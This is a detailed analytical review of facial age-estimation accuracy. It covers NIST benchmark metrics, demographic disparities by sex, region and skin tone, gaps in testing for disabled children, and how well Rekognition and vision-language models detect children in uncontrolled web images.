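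The headline rate is the best-known measure of whether the software stops American or British seventeen-year-olds from buying alcohol, but it includes nobody born in the United States or the United Kingdom. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity when it compares groups, so it leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as these two and France. The application photographs in the analysis show people born in 34 other countries.

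### What "57% correct" means for ages 13 to 16

A second set of results, under the heading "child online safety", concerns services meant for teenagers, such as a chat room that should exclude both younger children and adults. The software has to determine whether a person's age falls within a range, which is harder than determining whether it is above or below a single cutoff.

The first mean absolute errors for ages 13 to 16, from May 2024, ranged from 2.5 years (Yoti) to 5.2 years (Neurotechnology). That October, Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that a new Yoti algorithm had reduced the best weighted average to 1.88 years. The algorithm had a "true positive rate" of 0.57 for this age group.

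That 57% appears to be the share of people aged 13 to 16 whose estimated age was also 13 to 16, not the share of teenagers whom the software recognised as minors. The notes reproduced by ROC suggest this, because they define a false positive in this test as a person aged 17 to 22 whose estimated age is 13 to 16. The other 43% were estimated to be under 13 or at least 17. Many of them would still count as minors at a cut-off of 18, and nearly all would at 25.

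The 57% is about what one should expect, even from an algorithm with an MAE as low as 1.88 years. Under the normal model, that MAE corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and the band is only four years wide, from the thirteenth birthday to the eve of the seventeenth. Someone who has just turned 15, in the middle of the band, has about a 60% chance of an estimate inside it, and someone aged 16.5 has about a 42% chance of an estimate of 17 or over. Averaged over the whole band, the expected share inside is 55%. An error of two years is large relative to a four-year band, and adjusting the band's edges will not fix this, because widening it lets in more people from either side.

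Software can wrongly place both younger and older people in the 13-to-16 group. Yoti's algorithm put 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 there. A cut-off of 18 would still have classed these children correctly, but a service with a minimum age of 13 would have let them in. Other errors place people aged 17 to 22 in the group. These "false positives" are mostly adults mistaken for children, the reverse of what the term means in the Challenge 25 results on the same NIST page.

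### Why there is no best algorithm

By early 2026 ROC (2026) was advertising the lowest MAE in the world for ages 13 to 16. But Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the same algorithm ranked 15th for keeping children aged 8 to 12 out of the teenage group and 25th for keeping out people aged 17 to 22. The algorithm may pull its estimates towards the middle teens, which would reduce its errors on actual fifteen-year-olds but also place eleven-year-olds and twenty-year-olds in the teenage group. MAE for one age group can't show this because it excludes everyone outside the group.

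Other changes to the task also change the rankings. In September 2025, Idemia had the lowest missed-child rate at a cut-off of 25 and Regula came second, while two Yoti algorithms led on MAE for ages 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, Singal (2026) wrote that the best algorithm depends on the use case and listed age weighting, demographics, image resolution and thresholds among the factors that change the rankings.

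The source of the photographs can affect accuracy more than the choice of developer. On adults aged 18 to 24, the algorithm from Brno University of Technology had a competitive MAE of 2.8 years for mugshots but 10.5 years for visa photographs. Missed-child rates also depend on the source. When NIST moved from application photographs to border photographs of a similar population, the rate for Yoti's 2025 algorithm at a cut-off of 25 rose from 0.8% to 7.7% for boys aged 14 to 17 and from 5.6% to 19.7% for girls. Idemia's rose only from 0.2% to 0.5% for boys and from 0.9% to 1.3% for girls. The two algorithms' rates for boys in application photographs differ by less than a percentage point, so a buyer who looked only at those rates would judge both products excellent.

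The border photographs have lower resolution than the visa photographs, averaging 38 pixels between the pupils against 69, but they also have worse lighting and more turned heads. Hanaoka and colleagues say that they have not separated the effects of these differences. NIST has since begun to report MAE by the distance between the pupils in mugshots, which isolates resolution better because police take mugshots in a fairly uniform way. When this measure appeared in January 2026, Yoti led on it while Regula led on the comparison by region of birth, as Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported.

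The missed-child rate also depends on the weight given to each age, because it rises steeply through the teens. For Idemia's algorithm, the rate is 1.9% for seventeen-year-olds alone, with each group weighted equally, but 0.2% for boys and 0.9% for girls when all 14- to 17-year-olds in the application photographs are pooled.

Hanaoka and colleagues intended NIST's weighted "ineffectiveness" score to give the most weight to seventeen-year-olds, but the formula printed in the report gives more weight to younger people. The published scores appear to follow the printed formula, since they can be reproduced from the missed-child rates at each age by giving fourteen-year-olds about 64% of the weight and seventeen-year-olds about 3%. Yoti's 2025 algorithm has a published score of 1.6% at a cut-off of 25. With the weights in the intended order, it would be about 5.4%.

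The correction also changes the ranking of some algorithms. ROC's algorithm has a better published score than the latest one from the Czech Technical University (1.2% against 1.7%), but a worse score when the weights are applied as intended (about 5.3% against 4.2%). Anyone using these scores to choose a product should recalculate them from the rates by age.

### One person, many estimates

The tests on single photographs show how far the estimates are from the truth, but not how much one person's estimate depends on the moment the camera caught. Hanaoka and colleagues first looked at this with a 60-second phone video of their co-author Patrick Grother, split into 1,688 frames. The age estimates varied considerably from frame to frame even while he sat almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

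One man's video can't establish much, so NIST followed it with recordings of 482 people who only had to look straight at a camera for 30 seconds. The software estimates an age for each of the roughly 434,000 frames. NIST then averages the estimates for each person and measures how far the individual frames stray from that average. This measures only how consistent the estimates are, so a program that returned 40 for every face would get a perfect score.

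To measure the effect of head angle, NIST filmed 29 people as they turned to the right, back to the front and then to the left, by between 30 and 60 degrees depending on the person. NIST used each person's average age estimate when facing within six degrees of the camera as a reference. It then fitted a line relating the change from that reference to the sine of the angle, and reported the slope as the extra error at 90 degrees. The sample is small, and hardly anyone turned beyond 60 degrees, so the 90-degree figure is an extrapolation. It is reasonable for comparing algorithms but would be a bad basis for predicting errors on faces seen from the side.

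Glasses affect age estimates from still photographs too. NIST compared border photographs of the same travellers with and without glasses. Four of the six original algorithms made larger errors with glasses, for both men and women. Some estimates were too high and others too low, so an operator can't correct for glasses by subtracting a fixed number of years. The application photographs avoid the problem because officials had people remove their glasses.

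Averaging many frames would smooth out the effects of a blink or a smile, but not a lasting personal bias like Noah Kalina's. Another experiment suggests that such biases are substantial. Hanaoka gave five algorithms an earlier photograph of the same person, along with the person's age in it, before asking them to estimate the age in a new one. The MAE of Idemia's algorithm fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years and Neurotechnology's from 5.49 to 3.63, while Yoti's fell less, from 3.00 to 2.61.

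The practical use of this function is less clear. A service that holds a dated photograph of a customer, and knows how old the customer was in it, can calculate their present age from the date. NIST seems to share this doubt, since it now asks developers who submit the function to describe a real-world use for it.

### What a cooperative portrait leaves out

Everyone in the four collections posed for an official's camera. In most of the tests, the rate at which the software failed to find a face rounds to zero. Jumio's 4.3% on border photographs of young adults is a rare exception. Hanaoka and colleagues attribute the low rates to face detectors that rarely miss a cooperative subject. They also removed border photographs in which a face recognition program found more than one face, usually because someone was standing in the background. That was sensible for a test of age estimation, but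 because the subjects were posed and these photographs were removed, the results provide no information about two of the main ways software can miss a child in an ordinary picture: failing to detect the face and estimating the age of the wrong one.

The tests also omit some things that make online checks harder or easier. Nobody in them was trying to look older, and NIST does not measure the effect of make-up, disguises or a picture held up to the camera. It excludes live sessions in which a person can move into better light and try again. Detecting a teenager who holds up an older sibling's face on a second phone is the job of other software, which NIST evaluates separately if at all.

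NIST's rates are therefore best read as a measure of how algorithms perform when the face is clearly visible and the person cooperates. Some missed-child rates were several times higher with images from a webcam at a border desk, even though an officer was pointing the camera.

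## Who is misjudged: errors by age, sex, skin tone and ethnicity

Most of the rates so far are averages across groups that the software judges very differently. In NIST's August 2025 results, one algorithm estimated 22% of seventeen-year-old girls born in West Africa to be 25 or older, but none of the seventeen-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. Sex, ancestry, skin tone and the developer's choices could all contribute to this gap, and studies often fail to separate their effects, though the effect of age is more regular.

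### The pull toward the middle

Age estimators tend to guess too high for young people and too low for old ones. Athar and colleagues found this pattern in every photo collection they examined, with the error changing from overestimates to underestimates somewhere between ages 30 and 40. On CACD2000, a collection of celebrity photos, their estimator overestimated the age of people under 20 by 5.8 years on average and underestimated the age of people 60 and over by 8.8 years. On police mugshots, the figures were 0.8 and 3.5 years.

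Much of this follows from how estimators learn. A face rarely determines an age exactly. If a face could belong to a sixteen-year-old or a twenty-two-year-old, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average age of the training faces that look like it, and most training sets contain more adults than teenagers. In a simple model,

average estimate = m + w × (true age − m)

where m is the mean age in the training photographs and w, between 0 and 1, measures how well a face reveals age. Suppose the training ages have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 15, and a face reveals age to within a standard deviation of 4 years. Then w = 15² / (15² + 4²) = 0.93, and the software's estimates for seventeen-year-olds average 18.2.

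The same model predicts that the variance of the estimates will be 93% of the variance of the true ages. Athar and colleagues measured this ratio at 97% on Aadhaar's enrolment photographs, 92% on CACD2000 and 82% on AgeDB. The model doesn't fully explain the bias on CACD2000, where it would predict an overestimate of only around two years for teenagers. Athar and colleagues attribute the bias there to celebrity styling.

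A developer can undo the pull toward the mean by stretching the estimates away from it, but this also enlarges the random errors. In the example, their standard deviation would rise from 3.7 to 4 years. The correction still seems worthwhile for finding minors, since the share of seventeen-year-olds who pass a cut-off of 18 would fall from about 52% to 40%. However, the software would rank lower on a leaderboard based on average error.

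### Why babies are easy and teenagers are hard

Errors, measured in years, are smallest in early childhood because faces change fastest then. Athar and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.75 years for ages 0 to 5, 2.07 for ages 15 to 20 and roughly 4 from the mid-forties onwards.

The risk of misclassifying someone as a minor or an adult depends on both the error in years and how far their age is from the cut-off. A five-year-old is 13 years below a cut-off of 18, about 17 times the typical error at that age. Someone aged 17.5 is half a year below it, a quarter of the typical error at that age. Moving the cut-off changes which ages are hard to classify. Aadhaar also has an age limit of 5, because younger children can enrol without fingerprints or iris scans. The same software wrongly classified 4.95% of under-fives as 5 or older, despite its tiny average error.

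Some papers nevertheless describe younger children as especially hard to judge. Foitos and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this about children under 13 because prepubescent faces differ only subtly. Their own evidence is thin, since they discuss only one child's picture. Human observers disagreed a lot about that child's age, but the model's own uncertainty was low. Their models were also trained mostly on pictures of people aged 20 to 40, and their estimates differed from the apparent age by eight years or more on average.

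Better evidence comes from the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025), which reports an Australian government-funded test of commercial products. The MAE was 3.24 years for ages 10 to 12, 2.74 for 13 to 15 and 2.15 for 16 and 17. *Part D Age Estimation* attributes this partly to the amount and variety of training data at each age. NIST's results support that explanation. If young faces were inherently harder to judge, every algorithm should be less accurate on them, but results on the same photographs vary by algorithm. Regula's error at age 10 is about half its error at 17, while ROC's error is larger at 10 than at 17.

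These errors can matter even at ages far from 18. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that re-analysed the trial's data, says the trial recommended a system that would treat over 40% of ten-year-olds as over 16. A developer who expects only teenage and adult customers has little reason to train a system on ten-year-olds' faces, but ten-year-olds will try the service anyway.

### Sex and region of birth

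Software usually judges women's ages less accurately than men's. On Aadhaar's photographs, the mean absolute error was 3.10 years for women and 2.79 for men, and the gap was widest between ages 15 and 20. This small difference in average error is a poor guide to how many girls pass as adults, and Athar and colleagues advise auditing decisions instead.

Hanaoka and colleagues report such decisions for 12 groups, divided by sex and region of birth. For six of these groups, the table gives the percentage of seventeen-year-olds whom the software estimated to be 25 or older from the well-lit application photographs.

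| Developer | West African girls | West African boys | East Asian girls | East Asian boys | East European girls | East European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 7 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cognitec | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Innovatrics | 22 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dermalog | 14 | 5 | 29 | 5.4 | 31 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology | 9 | 10 | 26 | 37 | 14 | 6 |

Most algorithms pass girls more often than boys, and most of the 33 algorithms had their highest pass rate among West African girls. An average across groups can hide these differences. Innovatrics' algorithm passed 4.8% of seventeen-year-olds when all 12 groups counted equally, but its rate for West African girls was more than four times as high.

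Dermalog's algorithm did worst on East European girls and Neurotechnology's on East Asian boys, both clear exceptions to the usual ranking of groups. A buyer therefore can't assume that the ranking applies to a particular product, or that software that is accurate for one group of girls is accurate for another.

A reported rate of zero may also understate the true rate. The margins of error suggest that some groups contain only a few hundred seventeen-year-olds, and if none of 350 pass, the true rate could still be nearly 1%.

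Athar and colleagues suggest that cosmetics and styling make women's ages harder to estimate. This is plausible, but neither they nor NIST recorded who was wearing make-up. Imbalanced data probably contributes. On a mugshot collection that is 85% male, their mean absolute error was 2.05 years for men and 2.74 for women. But imbalance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a smaller gap remains on their Aadhaar test set, which has nearly equal numbers of men and women. The training set drawn from the same records is presumably balanced too.

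Girls also tend to go through puberty earlier, which might make them look older in their mid-teens. This could explain a gap that peaks between 15 and 20, but not the gaps among older adults or why some algorithms pass more boys than girls. The testers did not record pubertal stage, so this explanation remains a guess.

Software that overestimates the ages of women and girls lets more girls through, but it should also stop fewer adult women. One new algorithm fits this pattern. In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that Entrust's Onfido software failed to recognize 6.0% of adult women and 12.8% of adult men as old enough.

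### Have the gaps narrowed?

Several developers have submitted more than one algorithm to NIST, so their versions can be compared on the same seventeen-year-olds. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, which NIST uses to summarise how unequal the rates are across the 12 groups. It is 0 if all the rates are equal and rises as they become more unequal.

| Developer | Average of 12 groups | West African girls | East European boys | Gini |
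|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Technical University | 14.8% → 5.1% | 34% → 20% | 3% → 0.3% | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Cyberlink | 14.9% → 4.7% | 28% → 12% | 4% → 2% | 0.30 → 0.34 |
| Ondato | 10.8% → 7.8% | 30% → 22% | 1.1% → 0.6% | 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Nominder | 7.3% → 4.2% | 27% → 18% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.47 → 0.51 |
| Innovatrics | 5.5% → 4.8% | 22% → 22% | 0% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Idemia | 2.4% → 1.9% | 9% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 0.55 → 0.55 |
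| Neurotechnology | 35.3% → 16.9% | 64% → 9% | 6% → 6% | 0.41 → 0.32 |

In most rows, error rates fell for the worst-served girls and the gap in percentage points shrank. But relative inequality grew in five of the seven cases, because error rates fell by a larger proportion in other groups. Percentage points are more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many girls will get into an adult site, while the ratio between groups is more relevant to a complaint of discrimination.

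The Gini coefficient is a bad measure on its own because an algorithm can score well by performing poorly for every group. The algorithm from the Chinese firm AIlu has a coefficient of 0.13, among the most equal in the edition, but it wrongly passes 34% to 68% of seventeen-year-olds, depending on the group.

Biometric Update reports that demographic disparities fell further among the newest algorithms in 2026, with Innovatrics reducing its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years and Cognitec improving for East African women. Dermalog must have improved a lot for East European girls, whose rate was previously 31%. Its new average is 1.7% across 12 equally weighted groups, so no group's rate can exceed about 20%. Even with that average, the gap between groups could still be large.

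### Skin tone and Indigenous participants in Australia

The Age Assurance Technology Trial compared skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to classify how skin responds to the sun. Type 1 is the palest and type 6 the darkest.

| Skin type | Sample | MAE (years) | Ratio to average MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10,665 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| 3–4 | 10,107 | 2.60 | 0.96 |
| 5–6 | 2,268 | 3.01 | 1.11 |

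A text description of the same chart gives smaller sample sizes (10,107, 9,558 and 2,232) but the same error figures. The two versions also differ on a separate accuracy score, with skin types 5–6 scoring slightly better than types 1–2 in one and worse in the other. The sample sizes appear to be numbers of tests rather than people, so the number of dark-skinned people was presumably even smaller.

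The trial found the gap acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", which US regulators introduced to detect discrimination in employment. As the trial applied it, each group's MAE had to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average. The rule is poorly suited to this comparison because the average of 2.72 includes the dark-skinned group itself, with a third of the weight, which makes that group's error look closer to normal. Its error is 18% higher than that of types 1–2.

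A modest difference in MAE can produce a large difference in decisions. Under the normal model, someone aged 17.5 has a 0.9% chance of passing a cut-off of 25 if the MAE is 2.55 years, and a 2.3% chance if it is 3.01. This gap satisfies the four-fifths rule for average error but would badly fail it for missed children. According to the trial, examining the rates of missed children would strengthen its analysis.

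The Age Assurance Technology Trial had too little data to draw firm conclusions about Indigenous Australians. According to its report on age estimation, the subgroup samples were inadequate, and there was no consistent or statistically significant evidence of worse performance. *Part A*, the trial's main report, presents this as a finding of "no substantial difference" in outcomes for First Nations people, which such small samples can't support. A tester would need about 370 seventeen-year-olds in each group to distinguish reliably between missed-child rates of 2% and 6%.

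The Guardian then analysed the raw data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial had published this data but not the accuracy rates by background. Its director, Tony Allen, welcomed the analysis and said the trial hadn't reported everything that could be derived from the data. The analysis gives reason to doubt the reassuring summary, but it uses the same small samples, so the size of any gap for Indigenous teenagers is still unknown.

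### Skin, light, ancestry or training data?

The trial's explanation for its skin-tone gap is that darker skin reflects less light, so the camera records less detail. NIST's results suggest that this is not the main cause. If it were, good lighting should remove most of the gap, and dark-skinned people should have the highest error rates with every algorithm. But NIST's application photographs are well lit, and Innovatrics' error rate for West African girls is still about ten times its rate for East European girls. Dermalog's algorithm passes fewer than half as many West African girls as East European ones.

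Poor light could still greatly affect age estimates made on a phone in a dark bedroom. Testing this would require photographing the same people under several kinds of lighting and comparing how much the estimates change for each skin tone. The trial's comparison of skin types doesn't do this.

Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to classify skin tone. They argue that the Fitzpatrick scale measures pigmentation badly, that one can't judge skin type from a photograph without knowing the light and the camera, and that skin is only one of the features a neural network can use. Cheekbones, eyelids and jaws also differ between populations. Their own measure, region of birth, captures all these features at once, so it can show that a gap exists but not which feature causes it. It also treats Nigeria's many ethnic groups as one and merges Nigeria with Ghana, Senegal and five other countries.

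Labelling ethnicity by eye introduces other errors. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a study of bias in image generators, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to sort faces by race. The participants identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues had already merged these three groups because their classifier performed much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the others. If an audit labels these groups by appearance and reports a separate error rate for each, those rates may partly reflect mistakes in the labels.

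The evidence for training data as a cause is stronger, though mostly indirect. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) applied a classifier to widely used face datasets to rate skin tone on a ten-point scale, and found that none had a significant share of the five darkest tones. Commercial developers often have their own collections, so this doesn't establish what their software was trained on.

Comparing versions of the same product is more informative. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of seventeen-year-old West African boys, and its next one passed 10%. The rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%. The people, their skin and the lighting were the same both times, so the developer must have changed something that mattered mainly for African faces. New training data is the obvious explanation, but a different network or a correction to the output could also have had this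 effect.

Athar and colleagues tested an existing age estimator on Aadhaar's photographs, which show a predominantly South Asian population, and found an average error of 7.0 years. The error fell to 2.9 years after they kept most of the network fixed and trained its age-estimating layers on 1.45 million photographs from the same system. The new training data matched the test photographs in ancestry, but also in camera, framing and age range, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that retraining can reduce a large error on an unfamiliar population.

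### How people misjudge age

People make many of the same mistakes as age-estimation software. They overestimate the ages of the young and underestimate those of the old, and they tend to judge smiling faces as older, apparently because smiling wrinkles the skin around the eyes. In *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology*, Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022) compared human observers with a large sample of the software then available. The software was less accurate than the people and overestimated the ages of smiling faces by more. Its accuracy also fell more than people's did for older faces, and for women's faces compared with men's.

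Estimators have improved since the study, so its ranking of people and software may no longer hold. The study also compared age groups of adults, so it doesn't show how much a smile adds to the estimated age of a sixteen-year-old, who has few wrinkles to deepen. That effect would be worth measuring, because faces are usually neutral in visa photographs but not in holiday photographs.

A more serious human bias is adultification, which means perceiving or treating some children as older than they are. In *The Essence of Innocence* (2014), Goff and colleagues showed American students photographs of boys aged 10 to 17 next to descriptions of crimes. The students overestimated the ages of Black boys suspected of serious crimes by about four and a half years, enough to mistake a boy of 13 and a half for a legal adult. Their error was smaller for white and Latino boys.

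For *Girlhood Interrupted*, Epstein, Blake and González (2017) surveyed 325 American adults. Respondents thought that Black girls needed less protection and nurturing than white girls of the same age and knew more about sex. The survey measured beliefs about girls in general and did not ask respondents to guess ages from photographs, so it is not evidence of how old Black girls' faces look.

NIST's results for West African girls may not have the same cause as people's adultification of Black children, although the effect on a girl whom the software takes for an adult could well be similar. The students in Goff and colleagues' study knew what crime the boy was suspected of, while an estimator receives only a face. An estimator trained on apparent age, as guessed by people, would learn to adultify Black children if those people did, but one trained on recorded birth dates has no human guesses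 to imitate.

Existing tests can't answer this question for the children in the adultification research. NIST's regional comparison excludes people born in the United States, so it has no results for Black American teenagers. The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026) reports that charities in Britain fear software will adultify refugee children at the border.

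### Children the tests leave out

There is almost no evidence on how accurately age estimation works for disabled children. NIST breaks its results down by age, sex and region of birth, but not by disability, and the Free Speech Union says that the Australian trial produced no evidence about disabled people. The review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) names facial deformities as a possible source of bias but gives no error rate. Problems are likely because some genetic conditions change the facial proportions that estimators use to judge age, and scars or surgery may prevent the detector from finding a face at all. It is unknown whether the software overestimates or underestimates these children's ages, and the answer probably varies by condition.

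Children with unusual hormonal development may also be misjudged. A nine-year-old with very early puberty may look like a teenager, and a seventeen-year-old with delayed puberty may look thirteen. Hormone treatment or puberty blockers could also change how old a face looks. Athar and colleagues had photographs of only 26 transgender people, of all ages, among some 192,000 in their test set, and rightly considered this too few to report separately.

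Larger random samples would not help much. A condition that affects one child in 5,000 would appear about twice among 10,000 teenagers, so testers would have to recruit these children specifically to measure an error rate for them.

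## Accuracy on uncontrolled images: hidden faces, drawings and forensic material

Unlike NIST's posed portraits, pictures from the web or a seized hard drive include children seen from behind, small figures in crowds, blurred faces and cartoons. The main public test of child detection on such pictures is the Image-Caption Children in the Wild dataset, which Kireev and colleagues released in 2025.

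### Ten thousand pictures from the web

The dataset has 10,000 captioned pictures from a collection that Google assembled from web pages. Two of the researchers labelled every picture by apparent age. They counted drawings, statues and cartoon characters as people, as well as partly visible bodies and people in poor-quality images, as long as they could recognise a child. They labelled 1,675 pictures "child" and 8,262 "no child". They couldn't agree on the other 63 and left them out of the tests.

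Amazon's Rekognition detected 64.1% of the child images under the min-range rule, which compares the lower end of each face's age range with 18. Its false-alarm rate was 5.1%. Under the mid-range rule, which uses the midpoint of the range, it detected 61.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Rekognition found about 52 more child images with the min-range rule than with the mid-range rule, but wrongly flagged about 215 more images without children.

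Rekognition found no face in 15.5% of the child images, so no cut-off could raise the catch rate above 84.5%. Reaching that rate takes a cut-off so high that the software also flags 72.1% of the child-free images. The 84.5% also overstates how well the software detects children, because at that cut-off almost any face triggers the label. For example, a picture of a girl with her back to the camera counts as caught because her father's face is visible.

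The min-range rule missed about 600 child images, and only about 260 of these had no detected face. In the rest, the software found at least one face but gave none an age range starting below 18. Some of these images must show teenagers whose ages it overestimated, and others must show children whose faces it missed while detecting an adult's.

Kireev and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to classify images from their captions alone. It detected 45.9% of the child images, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. The model missed some obvious clues, such as a mention of high school students. Other captions contained no clue, including one about a dead whale on a beach for an image that also showed a child. One false alarm came from a caption about a "loft with twins", which presumably meant twin beds.

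Adding a second kind of evidence was much more useful than raising Rekognition's cut-off. Flagging an image if either method did so raised the catch rate to 75.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%. Raising the cut-off until Rekognition alone caught almost as many (74.9%) would have increased its false-alarm rate 5.5 times, to about 28%.

Google had cleaned up these captions, but messier ones may be no less useful, contrary to what Kireev and colleagues expected. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried a longer prompt on both kinds. DeepSeek identified 58.8% of child images from the cleaned captions and 67.5% from uncleaned captions in another collection. The pictures also differed between the collections, but Google's cleaning had removed names and dates, which may have been useful clues.

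### What the annotators' agreement proves

Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98 for their two annotators. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 63 disputed images out of 10,000, observed agreement is 99.4%. Two people who each picked "child" at random for 17% of the images would agree about 71.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.98. The published figure therefore seems to reflect only the disagreements that remained after the annotators had discussed them. Some of the disputes they settled were oversights, such as a child in the background whom one of them hadn't noticed. Others were disagreements about someone's age. Agreement must have been lower beforehand, but the paper doesn't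 report it.

A high kappa shows that two people can apply the labelling rules consistently, but their labels may still not match birth dates. If a sixteen-year-old looks 21 to both annotators, both will choose the label "no child". These two annotators also helped write the rules and compared notes as they worked, so their agreement is weak evidence that outsiders would agree with them.

Most pictures are also easy to label, which raises the score. Foitos and colleagues found a standard deviation of 4.2 years between observers' age estimates. With that much disagreement, two people independently judging someone whose average apparent age is 17 would disagree about whether the person is under 18 nearly half the time. Either few of the pictures showed people who looked this close to 18, or the labellers settled most of those cases by discussion. A detector could therefore do well on this dataset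 and still be bad at recognising seventeen-year-olds.

### Asking a model about the whole picture

Rekognition is an older baseline. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on the same pictures, including LLaVA-7B, a small open vision-language model. They asked LLaVA-7B whether each image contained a child. The table also shows the share of flags that would be correct if only 2% of images showed a child and the error rates stayed the same.

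| Method | Child images caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, mid-range rule | 61.0% | 2.5% | 33% |
| Rekognition, min-range rule | 64.1% | 5.1% | 20% |
| Rekognition, min-range rule, plus captions | 75.3% | 8.2% | 16% |
| LLaVA-7B, picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 14% |
| LLaVA-7B, plus captions and keywords | 93.9% | 35.0% | 5% |

LLaVA missed about 12% of the child images, a third as many as Rekognition missed under the min-range rule. Defining a child in the question as a person under 18 did not raise LLaVA's catch rate. Creţu and colleagues also checked whether LLaVA had gained an unfair advantage by seeing some of these pictures in training. When they removed those pictures, its catch rate changed by only two or three percentage points.

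The last row adds a list of 556 words and phrases associated with children. This raises the catch rate but also produces false matches, because the search finds strings of letters inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration". A developer who wants to remove children from a training set may accept these errors, but a moderator who has to look at every flagged picture probably can't.

Even the best combination missed 6% of the child images. Creţu and colleagues are sceptical of the 99.0% catch rate another group reported for a similar model. That group counted only child images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and excluded fictional children.

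They also ran Rekognition on 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a web collection limited to images with a detected face. Under the mid-range rule, it flagged 86.1% of the child images, compared with 61.0% for Children in the Wild, but its false-alarm rate was also higher (7.1% against 2.5%). Undetected faces explain only part of the difference, because excluding the child images in which Rekognition found no face would raise the 61.0% to about 72%. The remaining gap could come from images in which a child's face was hidden but an adult's was visible, from drawings, or from a different mix of ages.

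The most useful comparison covering newer models is *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 vision-language models and 22 specialised age estimators on the same 1,100 photographs from eight standard face datasets. The photographs show faces rather than whole scenes, so they test age estimation more than the ability to find a child in an image. With a cut-off of 18, the vision-language models mistook between 16% and 29% of minors for adults.

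| Model | Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| MiVOLO | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.8% | 2.1% |
| DEX | 60.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepFace | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages imply that only 104 of the photographs showed minors. With so few, the margin of error on a rate of 19% is nearly eight percentage points either way, so the order of the top few models means little. Ren and colleagues ran the test in February 2026, and several of the developers have since released newer models.

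The vision-language models may also have done better because they recognised famous people. Their lead over the specialised estimators was largest on two celebrity datasets. Ren and colleagues credit the context in these pictures, such as red carpets, but inferring age from a celebrity's identity would produce the same pattern.

DeepFace, a popular free package, classed all but one of the minors as adults, an error much too large to be a sampling accident. Nowak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour*, found the same problem on other photographs. DeepFace and another free package, InsightFace, gave children aged 5 to 12 average ages of 27 to 35. A researcher who uses either package at its default settings to look for children will find almost none.

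### Using the body as well as the face

MiVOLO had the lowest average error of the specialised estimators in Ren and colleagues' test. It combines information from a crop of the face and a crop of the body, which in principle should help when a face is small or turned away. Ren and colleagues attribute part of its accuracy to the body crop, but MiVOLO also has a more modern network than most of the others and a large private training set, so the comparison can't show how much the body crop contributed.

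In *Face and silhouette based age estimation for child detection system*, Lehmann, Pacut and Paziewski compared age estimates from the face with estimates from the whole clothed body in 2022 for a Polish child-protection project. Their face model classed 15% of people aged 13 to 17 as adults, and their body model classed 26% as adults. For children aged 3 to 12, the rates were 1% and 11%. The comparison is rough because many of the age labels for the body images were themselves software estimates based on the face. They also discarded every picture in which they couldn't detect exactly one face, so the results don't show how well the body model would judge a child whose face is hidden.

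Nowak's field trial comes closer to testing this. His prototype flags possible sightings of children in workplace video for human reviewers. It combines MiVOLO with a second model trained specifically for ages 0 to 12. It ran on six cameras at a farm in Zimbabwe for 17 days in July and August 2026. A residential child-care organisation on the same site kept a daily register, which listed 16 to 23 children.

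When an image showed a body but no face, the system returned an age of about 22 in 89% of cases. This was a default learned from the training data and carried almost no information about the person. A model that accepts pictures of bodies can't necessarily estimate age from them. A cut-off of 18 classifies every child given this default as an adult, and Nowak therefore excludes estimates made without a face.

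The best-placed of the six cameras captured a face for 35% to 39% of the people it tracked, and the other five for less than 2%. The system confirmed a child in 61 (48%) of the 128 video segments that showed a child with a detectable face. This figure excludes children whose faces the system never detected, so its detection rate for all children must be lower.

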